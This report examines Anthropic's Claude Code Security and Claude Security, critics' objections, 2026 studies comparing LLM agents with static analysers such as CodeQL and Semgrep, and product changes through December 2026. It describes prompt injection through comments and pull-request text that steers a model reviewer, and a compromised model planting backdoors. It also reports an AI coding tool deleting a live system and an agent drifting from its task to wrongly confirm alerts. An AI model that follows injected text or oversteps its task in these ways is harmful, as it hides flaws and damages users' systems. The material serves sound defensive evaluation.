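Sonar suggested that Claude Code Security would take over a different job from SAST, comparing it to the outside researchers whom companies pay through bug bounty programmes to find what everyone else missed. Sonar had an obvious interest in keeping the tool away from SAST budgets. Still, the comparison fits the bugs that Anthropic had publicised, which a model found through open-ended searching without a fixed list of rules.

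### How much of it was new

Berthoty also thought the launch largely repackaged security features that Claude Code already had. He had a good case, because `/security-review` had done much the same job on a smaller scale since August 2025. SecurityWeek also noted that similar tools from other companies had been available for some time.

StackHawk disagreed and called the new tool a "fundamentally different capability", citing the 500 open-source vulnerabilities. Those findings predate the product, so they are evidence about the model more than about the tool. A customer who ran `/security-review` with the same new model might have seen part of the improvement. The tool did add whole-codebase scans, extra verification and a dashboard, but nobody published a test that separated their effect from the model's.

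If Berthoty was mostly right, investors were reacting to a capability that had been on sale for half a year. After the August release, Pieter Danhieux, chief executive of Secure Code Warrior, had already said that everyone had known static test tools "would be dead eventually", and that it had happened faster than he expected.

### When the provider changes the model

A company that uses a model to find vulnerabilities depends on whoever maintains the model. Zahra Timsah, the chief executive of I-Gentic AI, told CSO Online that Anthropic can retrain or adjust its model without the customer's approval, and that this changes what counts as a vulnerability while the customer's "pipelines stay green". For example, one version might report the missing ownership check in the email endpoint, while the next might treat the function as one used by support staff and not report it, even though nobody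 has changed the code.

Ashley also said that customers cannot control or fully audit the safeguards Anthropic built into Opus 4.6 to detect hacking, so a company may be unable to tell why the model declined part of a task.

The usual remedy is to pin the version by naming one model in the configuration and changing it only after a test. The GitHub version of `/security-review` specifies its default model, Opus 4.1, so a team can at least see which one it is using. Before switching, the team can run the old and new models on code with known flaws. Because results vary, it needs several runs of each. If the old model reports a flaw in nine scans out of ten, a single miss by the new model means little, since the old one sometimes misses it too. But the old model would miss it three times in a row only once in a thousand tries, so three straight misses by the new model are good reason to suspect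 that it is worse at finding that flaw.

Pinning a model version lasts only until the provider retires it, and it also delays improvements. The chief executive of Knostic, another security company, told CSO Online that people who had tried Anthropic's offering two months earlier didn't understand how well it worked now.

Conventional scanners carry a milder form of the same risk. When Snyk sends a new rule to every customer, it also changes what counts as a vulnerability overnight. An engineer can usually trace a changed result to a particular rule and, if the rule set is open, read exactly what changed, but nobody can do that with a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Timsah is right that this is a new kind of dependence, although companies have relied on outside suppliers for parts of their security for years.

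### One model as author, reviewer and repairer

Many companies would use Claude to write code, find the flaws in it and repair them. Joshua Woodruff, the chief executive of MassiveScale.AI, objected that this makes the same model "both auditor and repair crew". He said no security team would let one person do both jobs without an independent review. Ravid Circus of Seemplicity called this "a single point of trust and a single point of failure" and worried that anyone who compromised the model could plant backdoors in many companies' code at once. Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs compared it to a developer signing off the security review of their own work.

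Anthropic responded by separating the roles. The February tool already had a verification step for findings. The plugin Anthropic released later also has a separate agent review each patch before the user sees it, and Anthropic's plugin page mentions "a panel of agents" for this review.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one faulty patch in ten. If a second one errs equally often but for unrelated reasons, only one faulty patch in 100 gets past both. If both err because they misunderstand the same library, the figure stays close to one in ten. Besides shared blind spots, Badhwar had named a shared context window (the text the model works from). A fresh agent starts with a new context, so it doesn't inherit the first agent's assumptions, but it keeps the blind spots if it runs on the same model.

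A reviewer from a different company, a taint rule or a working test provides a more independent check. StackHawk, which sells DAST, tried the later plugin on a small web application with a cross-site scripting flaw and a path traversal flaw. It wrote four tests that sent requests to the running program. Two failed before the plugin's patches, and all four passed afterwards. The tests confirmed the repairs without relying on any model's judgment, but they covered only those four requests.

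### Attackers with similar models

Woodruff was more worried about attackers than about the effect on other security companies. If Anthropic's model could find 500 serious flaws in open-source software, he argued, anyone running a similar model could find them too and keep quiet about it. Defenders have to review each patch, while attackers have "no review step". Anthropic conceded in its launch announcement that attackers would use AI to find weaknesses "faster than ever", but said defenders who move quickly can find and fix the same flaws first.

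The difference in review is real, but Woodruff overstates it a little. An attacker's model also produces false reports, which somebody has to test. But the attacker needs only one flaw that works and loses less by being wrong, because a failed attack wastes some time while a bad patch can break a product.

Attackers may not need the best model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the company Aisle used smaller, cheaper public models to reproduce many of the findings Anthropic had published for its later model, Claude Mythos Preview. This doesn't prove that the small models would have found the flaws unaided, because recognising a flaw that someone has already described is easier than discovering it. The result still suggests that withholding one strong model would protect defenders only for a limited time.

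Defenders have one clear advantage with private software, because they can give the model the source code and an outsider usually can't. With open-source software, both sides can read the same code, and the outcome depends on how fast maintainers fix the vulnerabilities they learn about. Attackers were already quick before these tools. Hughes cites VulnCheck figures in which nearly 30% of known exploited vulnerabilities were exploited on or before the day their CVE entry was published, up from 23.6% a year earlier.

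CSIS expected both sides to speed up, with neither gaining a lasting advantage. Eight months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that this had not yet reduced the danger enough.

### Code that influences its reviewer

A language model receives both its instructions and the code it is examining as text, and it can confuse the two. Anyone who controls part of a codebase can exploit this by adding text meant to change the model's behaviour, an attack called prompt injection. CSIS warned that such attacks on coding assistants often succeed and that many defences stop less than half of the sophisticated ones. An honest mistake, such as an outdated comment, can have a similar effect. For example, a model may drop a finding because a comment above `update_email()` states that another component already checks ownership, even though that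 component stopped doing so last year.

Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that its GitHub tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and advises using it only on trusted pull requests. This seriously limits its use in open-source projects, where strangers submit many of the changes and an automatic check would be most useful. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, warned that the access AI agents need for security work could itself expose their users to attack (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks*).

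Rule-based scanners have the advantage of not following instructions in ordinary comments, but the code they examine can still affect them. Many ignore lines marked with special comments. When CodeQL monitors the build of a stranger's project, the project's build scripts run on the user's machine. With either kind of tool, it is sensible to scan untrusted code on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

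### What human approval can catch

Anthropic's general safeguard was to have developers approve every patch. Ashley praised this as a pattern companies would want for other AI agents too. But Woodruff pointed out that it fails if reviewers approve patches without properly checking them, and Flavio Villanustre, security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, expected some people to cut corners. Forrester cited a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a live system. Amazon blamed a user's excessive permissions. The case is mainly relevant to companies that might later automate approval.

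A careful reviewer can reject a harmful patch or a false alarm, but won't see a flaw that the tool leaves out because of a new model version, a shared blind spot or a misleading comment. To notice the omission, a team would need another source of findings, such as a rule-based scanner or a penetration test.

Several specialists told CSO Online that unreliable results were nothing new in security tools. Hughes writes that 60 to 80% of what conventional scanners flag can't be exploited. AI models have a poor record too. NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* reports that Justin Cappos, a professor who helped design the format of a US government competition for AI security tools, said models had done better than expected but called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

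In February, nobody could say which kind of tool made more errors. Isaac Evans, chief executive of Semgrep, said he was excited about Claude Code Security but had not tried it. He complained that none of the companies building such models had published detailed statistics on how many false positives the models produced or how much the work cost.

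## Tests of language models against static analysers during 2026

In five studies from 2026, university researchers measured language models, rule-based scanners or a combination of the two. Their results include some of the statistics that Isaac Evans of Semgrep had said in February were missing. The researchers did not test Claude Code Security itself. The closest substitutes they tested were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Claude Code Security used at launch.

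### Known flaws in C, C++ and Java

Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison in January 2026 and later updated it with newer models. They used 265 known vulnerabilities from three public collections, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. The C and C++ flaws are memory errors, such as never releasing memory or using it after release. The Java flaws are path traversal, three kinds of injection, and files or connections left open. The test cases include no access control or business logic flaws, so they should suit conventional scanners.

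Claude Code ran with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Both agents could search the files and run commands but not search the web. The researchers told them which kind of flaw to look for. For the scanners, the researchers selected the ready-made rules that matched these kinds of flaw, 48 for CodeQL and 59 for Semgrep.

They then ran the same tools on current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, about 25 million lines in all, this time measuring only the share of reports that were false.

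| Tool | Known C/C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | False share of reports, current C/C++ code | False share of reports, current Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 65 of 110 (59%) | 127 of 155 (82%) | 74% | 82% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 of 110 (60%) | 99 of 155 (64%) | 9% | 32% |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 (14%) | 22 of 155 (14%) | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 (7%) | 100% | 93% |
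| SpotBugs | not applicable | 23 of 155 (15%) | not applicable | 86% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | not applicable | 86% | not applicable |

The two agents found between four and six times as many known flaws as CodeQL, and outperformed it even where taint tracking should be strong. Claude Code found 44 of the 49 path traversals, compared with CodeQL's 16, and 18 of the 28 cross-site scripting flaws, compared with CodeQL's 1. These results don't fit well with Semgrep's 2025 trial, in which models seemed good at context and poor at following data. The newer models may explain the difference.

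The scanners also found few flaws that the model-based tools had missed. CodeQL contributed at most three discoveries of its own for each kind of flaw. Forrester's argument about bundled scanners depends on this overlap. If the overlap held generally, a company that already had a good agent would lose few findings by cancelling its scanner.

This result may not hold generally, because public collections of known flaws probably contain more than their share of the flaws that scanners miss. Many projects run scanners during development and fix what they report before release, so those flaws never enter a collection. The models may also have seen the known flaws in training, since they were already public. Li and colleagues read the logs of the agents' sessions and found no sign that the agents relied on a remembered vulnerability record, but a model could benefit from familiarity without mentioning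 it.

### What the agents overlooked

In C and C++, the two agents missed 89 flaws between them. In 80 of these cases, the agent either failed to recognise a relevant function or never examined where the program used it. One missed flaw was a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines. The program allocated memory through its own function, `nlmsg_new`, and returned without freeing it. Both agents searched the file for names that looked relevant but missed `nlmsg_new`. Missed flaws tended to be in larger files, which gives some support to Sonar's complaint that a model's coverage is opportunistic.

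Sometimes an agent reached the relevant code but analysed it incorrectly. In the image program ImageMagick, a function reserves memory and releases it further down, but may return early and skip the release. Claude Code found the release and classified the code as safe.

To measure the effect of such project knowledge, the researchers gave the tools a list of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory. With the list, CodeQL found 28 of the 50 known memory leaks, up from 3. Codex went from 34 to 45, and Claude Code from 40 to 48. Much of CodeQL's deficit therefore came from missing information rather than a weakness in its engine. Some of the deficit remained because CodeQL's standard queries concentrate on memory held by a local variable. They are written on the assumption that another part of the program will release memory stored in a field of a larger object.

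Li and colleagues also tested five research tools that give a language model a fixed role in a larger process. One, RepoAudit, uses the model to trace paths through the code and then applies set logic to the result. With GPT-5.4 it found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws, while Codex found 66 with the same model. RepoAudit handled unfamiliar functions poorly, and its later steps often could not use the model's path descriptions. Evidently, even a strong model can perform poorly if the surrounding program restricts what it can examine.

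IRIS combines the two methods more directly. A model labels a project's functions as possible sources and sinks, CodeQL tracks the data between them, and the model reviews the resulting paths. IRIS with GPT-5.4 found 33 of 105 Java flaws of the four kinds it covers, nearly twice the 17 that CodeQL found alone. Claude Code, an agent that could read the code freely, found 82.

### False alarms, time and money

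On the 24 current projects, Codex reported 44 flaws, of which 35 were real, and Claude Code reported 131, of which 28 were real. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, a reviewer would spend about 19 minutes per real flaw with Codex and 70 minutes with Claude Code. Codex also made more tool calls, such as file searches, before reporting a flaw, with 32 per report against Claude Code's 21.

The researchers used Codex to judge whether each report was real, including Codex's own reports, so these numbers may be biased. Human checks make this less of a concern. Reviewers agreed with 94% of the 621 verdicts they checked. They checked up to five reports with each verdict for every tool in every project, so their sample should include all 44 of Codex's reports. However, each agent ran only once, and a second run might have given different totals.

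An agent can have a low share of false reports and still miss most defects. CodeQL made 6,345 reports on one multimedia project, gpac. About three quarters were false, mostly because CodeQL didn't account for the project's guarantee that certain functions never return an empty result. But if the sample is representative, the remaining quarter is roughly 1,500 real defects, compared with 63 from both agents across all 24 projects. The researchers did not establish how many of the 1,500 an attacker could exploit.

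The reasons for false alarms differ between the tools. For CodeQL, the most common reason (36%) was that the analysis stopped before reaching another function or file that made the code safe. For Claude Code, it was mistaking harmless code for dangerous code (42%), followed by stopping the analysis too early (19%). In the Linux kernel, for example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a function that doesn't clean up when it fails, but missed that the function's caller does the cleanup.

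Claude Code averaged 13 minutes per project and Codex 15, which was faster than CodeQL at 21 minutes but slower than Semgrep at less than one. Claude Code cost an average of $9.67 per project and Codex $5.38, or about $8.30 and $3.70 for each real flaw found. Among the research tools, RepoAudit with an older Claude model cost $1,248 on one project, and another tool took 77 hours.

### Letting a model filter a scanner's alerts

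Chris Hughes had thought the most promising approach was to keep a conventional scanner and use a model to filter out its false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which also first appeared in January, measured how many real flaws such filtering removes as well.

They used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs written for testing scanners. Of these, 1,415 contain a flaw and 1,325 only look as if they might. This simplified version of one harmless program shows the idea:

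```java
settings.put("greeting", "hello");
settings.put("name", userInput);
String word = settings.get("greeting");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + word);
```

The last line runs an operating-system command, and untrusted input enters `settings`. But the program retrieves the other value, which is always "hello". CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged the original program because they don't track which value is stored under which name.

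The scanners CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern ran with their default rules. Of the 1,325 harmless programs, 1,303 (98.3%) received an alert from at least one scanner. The researchers then gave the alerts to Claude Sonnet 4 running in SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model open files and run commands. Afterwards, 6.3% of the harmless programs still had an alert.

The same agent also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it assessed, or 22%. If the scanners had flagged every vulnerable program, the filter would have raised precision from 52% to 93% and lowered recall from 100% to 78%. The losses were very uneven:

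| Kind of flaw | Real flaws the agent dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the "secure" setting | 50% |
| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 77% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The last four rows account for about 290 of the 314 lost flaws. An agent can settle an injection alert by tracing the data, but deciding whether an encryption method is too weak is partly a matter of policy, and the agent often treated such alerts as advice on good practice. A team could sensibly let a model close injection alerts and leave the others to people. Xiong and Zhang advise against fully automatic suppression.

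Results on real projects varied with the model. A security specialist reviewed 50 CodeQL alerts from vulnerable versions of Java projects and judged 31 of them false. OpenHands, an agent framework, removed 93.3% of false alarms when running GPT-5, the best published score. But it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real problems among the alerts it completed, too many for it to be useful as a filter. With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands removed 21 of the 31 false alarms and dismissed 2 of 19 real problems. With DeepSeek Chat, it dismissed no real problems but removed only 12 false alarms.

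To rule out memorised answers, Xiong and Zhang also tested 50 alerts from C and C++ code whose vulnerabilities were fixed 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. SWE-agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 1 of the 28 real problems. With a single prompt and no tools, the same model recognised only 8 false alarms, even when the researchers pasted in the files the agent had opened. The gain therefore came from looking things up step by step rather than from having more text.

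This result is less impressive for security than it sounds. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms were about unused variables, which are rarely vulnerabilities. The agent can refute such an alarm just by searching for the variable's name later in the code.

Working in more steps can also make results worse. On the OWASP Benchmark, DeepSeek Chat left 11.2% of the harmless programs flagged when it answered in a single step and 13.1% when it worked through SWE-agent. In 145 cases, it was right in a single step but wrong as an agent. The logs show that it moved from checking the alert to looking for any problem, such as an error message that reveals too much, and then marked the original alert as correct.

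Filtering with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 15 cents per alert, much less than 15 minutes of an engineer's time.

### Four WordPress plugins and the meaning of 63%

Three more studies followed in June. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) examined four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability that an attacker could use without logging in. Semgrep's free edition, with its public rules for PHP, WordPress and general security, found none of the four vulnerabilities, though it reported 19 other issues. The six language models in the test found three of the four.

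Four flaws is a very small sample, since a scanner that catches half of all such flaws would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Semgrep's free edition tracks taint only within a single function, and the researchers note that better rules might have found more. The test is fair evidence about what a small plugin developer gets from Semgrep without paying or writing rules, but weak evidence about rule-based scanning as a method.

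The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported the known flaw in 38 of its 60 attempts, a detection rate of 63%. Each model examined each of the four plugins with five different prompts, and the researchers repeated everything three times. The rate is therefore the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over these prompts and plugins, and not the share of flaws found. The other models scored between 35% and 48%.

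The models failed in all 90 attempts on one of the four plugins, so none could have scored above 75%. On the other three plugins, Claude succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts, or 84%.

The undetected flaw was in Responsive Lightbox, a plugin for displaying images. The plugin escapes a visitor's text to make it harmless, but then rearranges it with a search-and-replace that makes it dangerous again. Models that reached this code ruled out an attack because of the escaping. A taint rule that lists the escaping function as a sanitizer would also stop tracking the text there. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the site's owner has switched on an optional setting, which may have led some models to skip the code.

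Neef and colleagues also measured variation between runs. They counted a model as consistent on a plugin and prompt if all three runs found the flaw or all three missed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent in 95% of cases, Codex in 85%, Claude and the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 in 75%, and two Qwen models in only 50%. Much of Gemini's consistency came from missing the same flaws every time, and it found the known flaw in only 48% of its attempts.

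In the published figures, Claude gave the same result in all three runs for 15 of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. The five combinations for Responsive Lightbox always failed. Since Claude succeeded 38 times in total, the other ten consistent combinations must always have succeeded, and the remaining five must each have succeeded once or twice. Every prompt therefore found each of the other three flaws at least once in three runs. Repeating the scan made up for every miss that was due to chance, but it did not help with the Responsive Lightbox flaw, which the model misunderstood.

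The five prompts ranged from "Find vuln." to a detailed procedure, and two named the kind of flaw to look for. Naming the kind of flaw generally helped, but a longer and more elaborate prompt made little difference. A user doesn't know in advance which kind of flaw a plugin has, but could run the prompt once for each common kind.

The study didn't measure precision, because the researchers only searched the models' more than 1,600 findings for the four known flaws. The 63% therefore doesn't measure how many of the findings were real. One of Claude's reports alone listed 48 findings, and someone would have to check them all.

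### Small models on a laptop

In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models they tried could not replace these tools. They ran three open models (gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5) on a gaming laptop and compared them with Bandit, a free rule-based scanner for Python, on three open-source programs. A small program sent each file to the model separately, always with the same prompt.

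Bandit reported 41 issues of medium or high severity, with four in one program, 37 in another and none in the third. Each model matched one of the four and at most about 3% of the 37. The recall of zero listed for the third program is not meaningful because there were no issues to match.

Yohn and colleagues give a range of 49% to 90% for false-positive rates in their discussion, but the rates in their results table run from 14% to 89%. The models reported `calendar.MONDAY`, a constant in Python's standard library, as a secret password or key, and they often invented file names and line numbers. A scan with a model took one to four hours, compared with less than a minute for Bandit.

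The study's design also prevented any model from outperforming Bandit, because it defined recall as agreement with Bandit. A model received no credit for finding a real flaw that Bandit had missed, and correctly ignoring one of Bandit's false alarms counted as a miss. Qwen2.5 reported a possible path traversal that Bandit had not, but the researchers had no way to score it.

The study is good evidence that a small model with one fixed prompt is no substitute for a free scanner, but it is little evidence about open models in general. In the WordPress test, the open model MiniMax M2.5, which ran on a research institute's hardware and could explore the whole plugin, matched Gemini's detection rate and slightly exceeded Codex's.

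### More rules, more alarms

Zhang and colleagues audited the agent program OpenClaw but tested no language-model scanner. Semgrep's Pro version and CodeQL together found only 31% of the later vulnerabilities with standard rules, but each found at least two thirds with custom rules.

Those figures use a generous standard, which credits a scanner with finding a vulnerability if it reported anything in a file that the later fix changed. The researchers chose this standard because a fix often changes lines some distance from the flaw. But a rule set that raises alarms in many files will score well under it, partly by luck.

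On the current version of OpenClaw, the custom rules produced 3,473 reports in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of them and found 6 correct, a precision of 12%. At 15 minutes per report, checking takes more than two hours for each real finding. Broad rules produced most of the reports, but all six correct ones came from narrow rules, such as one for error details that the program sends back to the user.

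On OpenClaw, which has more than 16,000 JavaScript and TypeScript files, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries had not finished after four hours each, including the one for command injection. The researchers don't claim that these queries fail on other programs.

Even the custom rules missed some vulnerabilities. A typical example is a list of forbidden commands that omits a dangerous one. The code looks the same whether or not the list is complete, so only a person or model that knows which commands belong there can spot the omission. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the rules first and then a more semantic analysis. Xiong and Zhang tested much the same arrangement, but with standard rules and on other programs.

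### Why the results differ so much

Across these studies, Semgrep found between none and two thirds of the known flaws, and language models found between almost none and more than 80%. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents and found that their methods of assessment were often impossible to compare. A few comparisons within single studies are more informative because the researchers changed only one thing.

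Detection depends partly on the choice of model. On the same plugins and prompts, the detection rate ranged from 35% for Qwen 3.5 to 63% for Claude Opus 4.6. What the model is allowed to do matters at least as much, as the gap between RepoAudit and Codex shows. The laptop study used weak models and showed them one file at a time, so either could have caused its poor results.

The rules had a similarly large effect on the scanners' results. Li and colleagues' list of memory functions and Zhang and colleagues' custom rules both multiplied CodeQL's recall. The prompts in several tests gave the models similar help by naming the kind of flaw. A product that searches for every kind of flaw at once may do worse than an agent given such a hint, unless the product checks for each kind in turn.

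The samples are small, so the percentages are uncertain. If the alerts were a random sample, recognising 21 of 22 false alarms would be compatible with a true rate as low as 77%. Six correct reports out of 50 could mean a precision of about 5% to 24%.

Memorised answers probably affect these results less than one might fear. When Xiong and Zhang gave the models only the names of the OWASP test programs, the models did no better than chance at guessing which were vulnerable. Neef and colleagues chose flaws that had become public in September and October 2025, probably after the models' training data ended. In early trials, some agents looked up the published reports on the web, so the researchers forbade browsing. In November 2026, *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, by Tian, Yu and colleagues, reported that Claude Code had detected every known vulnerability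 in 40 JavaScript applications. These vulnerabilities had all been disclosed after the models were released.

The term "false-positive rate" is also confusing because it is used for two different measures. Xiong and Zhang's 6.3% is the share of harmless programs that still carried an alert, while the 74% for Claude Code on current C and C++ code is the share of reports that were wrong. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many of the original alerts are real. In the OWASP Benchmark, about half of the flagged programs are vulnerable, so only 7% of the alerts left after filtering are false. If a company's scanner produced 1,000 alerts, of which 50 were real, a filter with the same error rates would keep 39 real alerts and 61 false ones, so 61% of the alerts developers saw would be false.

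## How Claude Security and the established scanners changed, March to December 2026

The university studies left out Anthropic's own product, which changed several times during the research. On 30 April 2026 the company turned the limited preview into a public beta and shortened the name to Claude Security. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), hundreds of organisations had tried the preview and wanted regular coverage more than one-off audits. The beta added scheduled scans, scans of a single directory, and exports to the systems companies use to track findings.

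| Date in 2026 | Version | Model that scans | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Claude Code Security, limited preview | Opus 4.6 | Enterprise and Team customers and open-source maintainers, on application |
| 30 April | Claude Security, public beta | Opus 4.7 | Enterprise customers |
| 22 July | Claude Security plugin for Claude Code | Whichever models the user's account offers | Paying Claude Code users |
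| 21 October | New version of the hosted service | Claude Mythos, with other models for simple steps | Enterprise customers |
| Early December | Plugin job for pull requests on GitHub | Whichever models the account offers | Customers with API access or a third-party provider |

In April Anthropic promised that customers on its Team and Max plans would soon get the hosted service, but in December it was still limited to Enterprise. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a separate free service now available to open-source maintainers. Enrolled projects receive reports directly from the company's strongest models, without the human review that Anthropic otherwise does first.

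### The plugin and its agents

The plugin runs the scan inside Claude Code on the user's machine. *OpenAI Open Sourced Its Security Scanner* (dsebastien, 2026) dates the plugin's release to 22 July. At first it had one command, `/claude-security`, and could scan a codebase, scan a set of changes, and write patches.

Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* describes a full scan as the work of several agents. The first agents map the program's components and the connections between them. The scan then builds a threat model for each component. Research agents search the code for flaws, and separate verifier agents examine every finding before it reaches the report. According to Anthropic's plugin page, ordinary program code tallies the verifiers' verdicts, so a model can't misreport the tally.

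For the email endpoint from the first section, the map would show that any logged-in user can reach `update_email()`. The threat model would include customers who try to take over each other's accounts. A research agent would notice that the function accepts the user number in the form without checking it. A verifier would look for something that makes this harmless, such as the `check_owner` function that runs before every request, and would reject the finding if there was such a safeguard.

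Each report has a coverage section listing what the agents did and didn't examine. This partly addresses Sonar's complaint that model-based scanning is opportunistic, because a team can at least see which folders need another scan. Users can also choose a scan's effort level, and by December there were three. The lowest skips the architecture map, and the highest spends longer searching the same code. If a scan of a large repository finds less than expected, Anthropic recommends the highest level, a second scan or both.

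Patches go through their own check. One agent drafts the change in a scratch copy of the repository, and a second agent reviews it for new problems and runs the project's tests if it can. The reviewer must confirm that the patch fixes its one finding, adds no vulnerability and leaves everything else working as before. If it can't, the user gets a note explaining why instead of a patch. The reviewer has much less evidence when a project has no tests, and in July Anthropic said the patch's note would mention this.

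A scan may not run entirely on the model the user chose. Claude Fable, the general version of Anthropic's strongest model, has safeguards that flag some requests about hacking. Claude Code then repeats the flagged request on an Opus model, but if the customer uses Claude through another company's cloud, the request may be refused instead.

### Continuous scans of several repositories

The hosted version of 21 October replaced scheduled scans with continuous ones. A team creates a project, connects up to eight repositories and chooses a branch and a set of folders in each. Claude reads the code, drafts a threat model and runs a thorough first scan as a baseline. It then checks regularly for new commits and scans the changes. *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the risk and size of a change determine how thoroughly Claude scans it. Anthropic says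 there is no fixed schedule.

Scanning several repositories together matters because large applications often consist of services that different teams maintain. Suppose one repository holds the website and another the service that stores accounts:

```python
# website repository
@app.post("/profile/email")
@login_required
def update_email():
    accounts.set_email(request.form["user_id"],
                       request.form["email"])

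# accounts repository
def set_email(user_id, email):
    # the caller has already checked ownership
    save_email(user_id, email)
```

Someone who reads only the website's code may assume that the accounts service checks ownership, and someone who reads only the accounts service will find a comment saying that the caller does. The missing check becomes obvious only when the same reader sees both. A team can also connect a repository for context alone, so that Claude reads it but reports no flaws in it. This would be useful for the settings of a gateway that rejects mismatched user numbers, because they would show that nobody can exploit this code.

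Teams can correct the threat model by editing it, adding documents such as architecture descriptions, or telling Claude in the project's chat why a finding is wrong. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the compliance software company Vanta, wrote the company's risk policy into the threat model, emphasizing what outside users can reach. The findings then matched Vanta's priorities, according to a statement in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026).

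Claude uses the threat model to decide what to report, and Anthropic warns plugin users that a wrong statement in it can hide a vulnerability. For example, if someone writes that a gateway checks every user number and the company later removes the gateway, scans may continue to treat the email endpoint as safe. Dismissing a finding by mistake can also hide a vulnerability, because the finding doesn't come back in later scans. The mistake lasts as long as one on a conventional scanner's ignore list.

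Fix tracking addresses a problem Semgrep's researchers described in 2025, in which a flaw can drop off a company's list just because one scan missed it. Claude Security keeps the finding open, checks it against the code that changed, marks it fixed when a repair arrives, and reopens it if a later scan finds the flaw again. But the check relies on a model's judgement, so it may accept a faulty repair. For example, it might close the email finding after a developer added an ownership check that a second route to the same function bypasses.

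### Price and data

Anthropic charges for the tokens (small pieces of text a model reads and writes) used in a project's scans, threat model, chat and checks on fixes. There is no platform fee, but each user needs a premium seat on an Enterprise plan. Eligible companies get up to $25,000 in free usage a month for two months, and no credits last beyond 31 December 2026. For companies that were already customers in October, the credits run from 21 October to 21 December. Most early users have therefore not yet paid the full cost of continuous scanning. Users can set a spending limit and see each project's daily cost, but Anthropic's help page gives no typical price for a scan.

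Veracode argued in May that the costs rule out frequent use. It put the AI computing cost of Anthropic's two-week review of Firefox at about $4,000, and wrote that scanning hundreds of applications continuously could cost more than $15,000 "per run", including reviewing the results. Veracode doesn't make clear whether a run covers one application or all of them. If it covers all 200 applications in Veracode's example, $15,000 comes to $75 each, which many companies would consider cheap. Li and colleagues measured an average cost of under $10 per project with Claude Code, but their test covered a narrow set of flaws and didn't include a hosted service's extra steps.

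The hosted service doesn't support zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps none of the customer's data. Cornelißen points out that this matters more than usual because the service reads all of a company's source code and uses it to build a threat model of the company's systems. Anthropic directs customers who need zero data retention to the plugin, which runs in their own environment, but only the hosted service scans code with the Mythos model.

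### Blocking a merge

In early December the plugin also began checking pull requests. Smith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, that Claude Security now works with GitHub Actions, which runs automatic jobs on a repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, the job comments on each proposed change, suggests fixes and can block the merge. Teams can also schedule it to scan the entire repository.

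In its documentation, Anthropic advises using the job only where the team trusts everyone who can push changes, because anyone who can add text or code to the pull request's branch can steer the scan, make it run their code and spend money through its credentials. By default, the job fails for pull requests from forks, the separate copies that outside contributors usually work in. In a public repository, the review may also reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers. The job is therefore much more suitable for a company's private code than for open-source projects.

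Scan time could also be a problem. Veracode wrote in May that most build systems stop a check after 10 to 15 minutes, while deep AI analysis of a codebase typically takes eight hours or more. This objection applies to baseline scans. A pull request scan starts from a small change, although the agents still read the rest of the repository for context, and how long it takes depends on what they examine.

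Anthropic had gone further with a separate product a week earlier. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a set of agents that review code, fix pull requests and approve changes according to a policy. Anthropic had presented human approval as the main safeguard of Claude Code Security, and Claude Security still requires it for every patch. A company that lets agents approve other code changes would have to decide whether security fixes should still need human approval.

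### Codex Security and OpenAI's case against starting from SAST

OpenAI released its scanner, Codex Security, as a research preview in March 2026. it-daily reports that ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu customers could use it, with the first month free. The tool grew out of Aardvark, which OpenAI had announced four months before Claude Code Security, although Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* presented it as following in Anthropic's footsteps.

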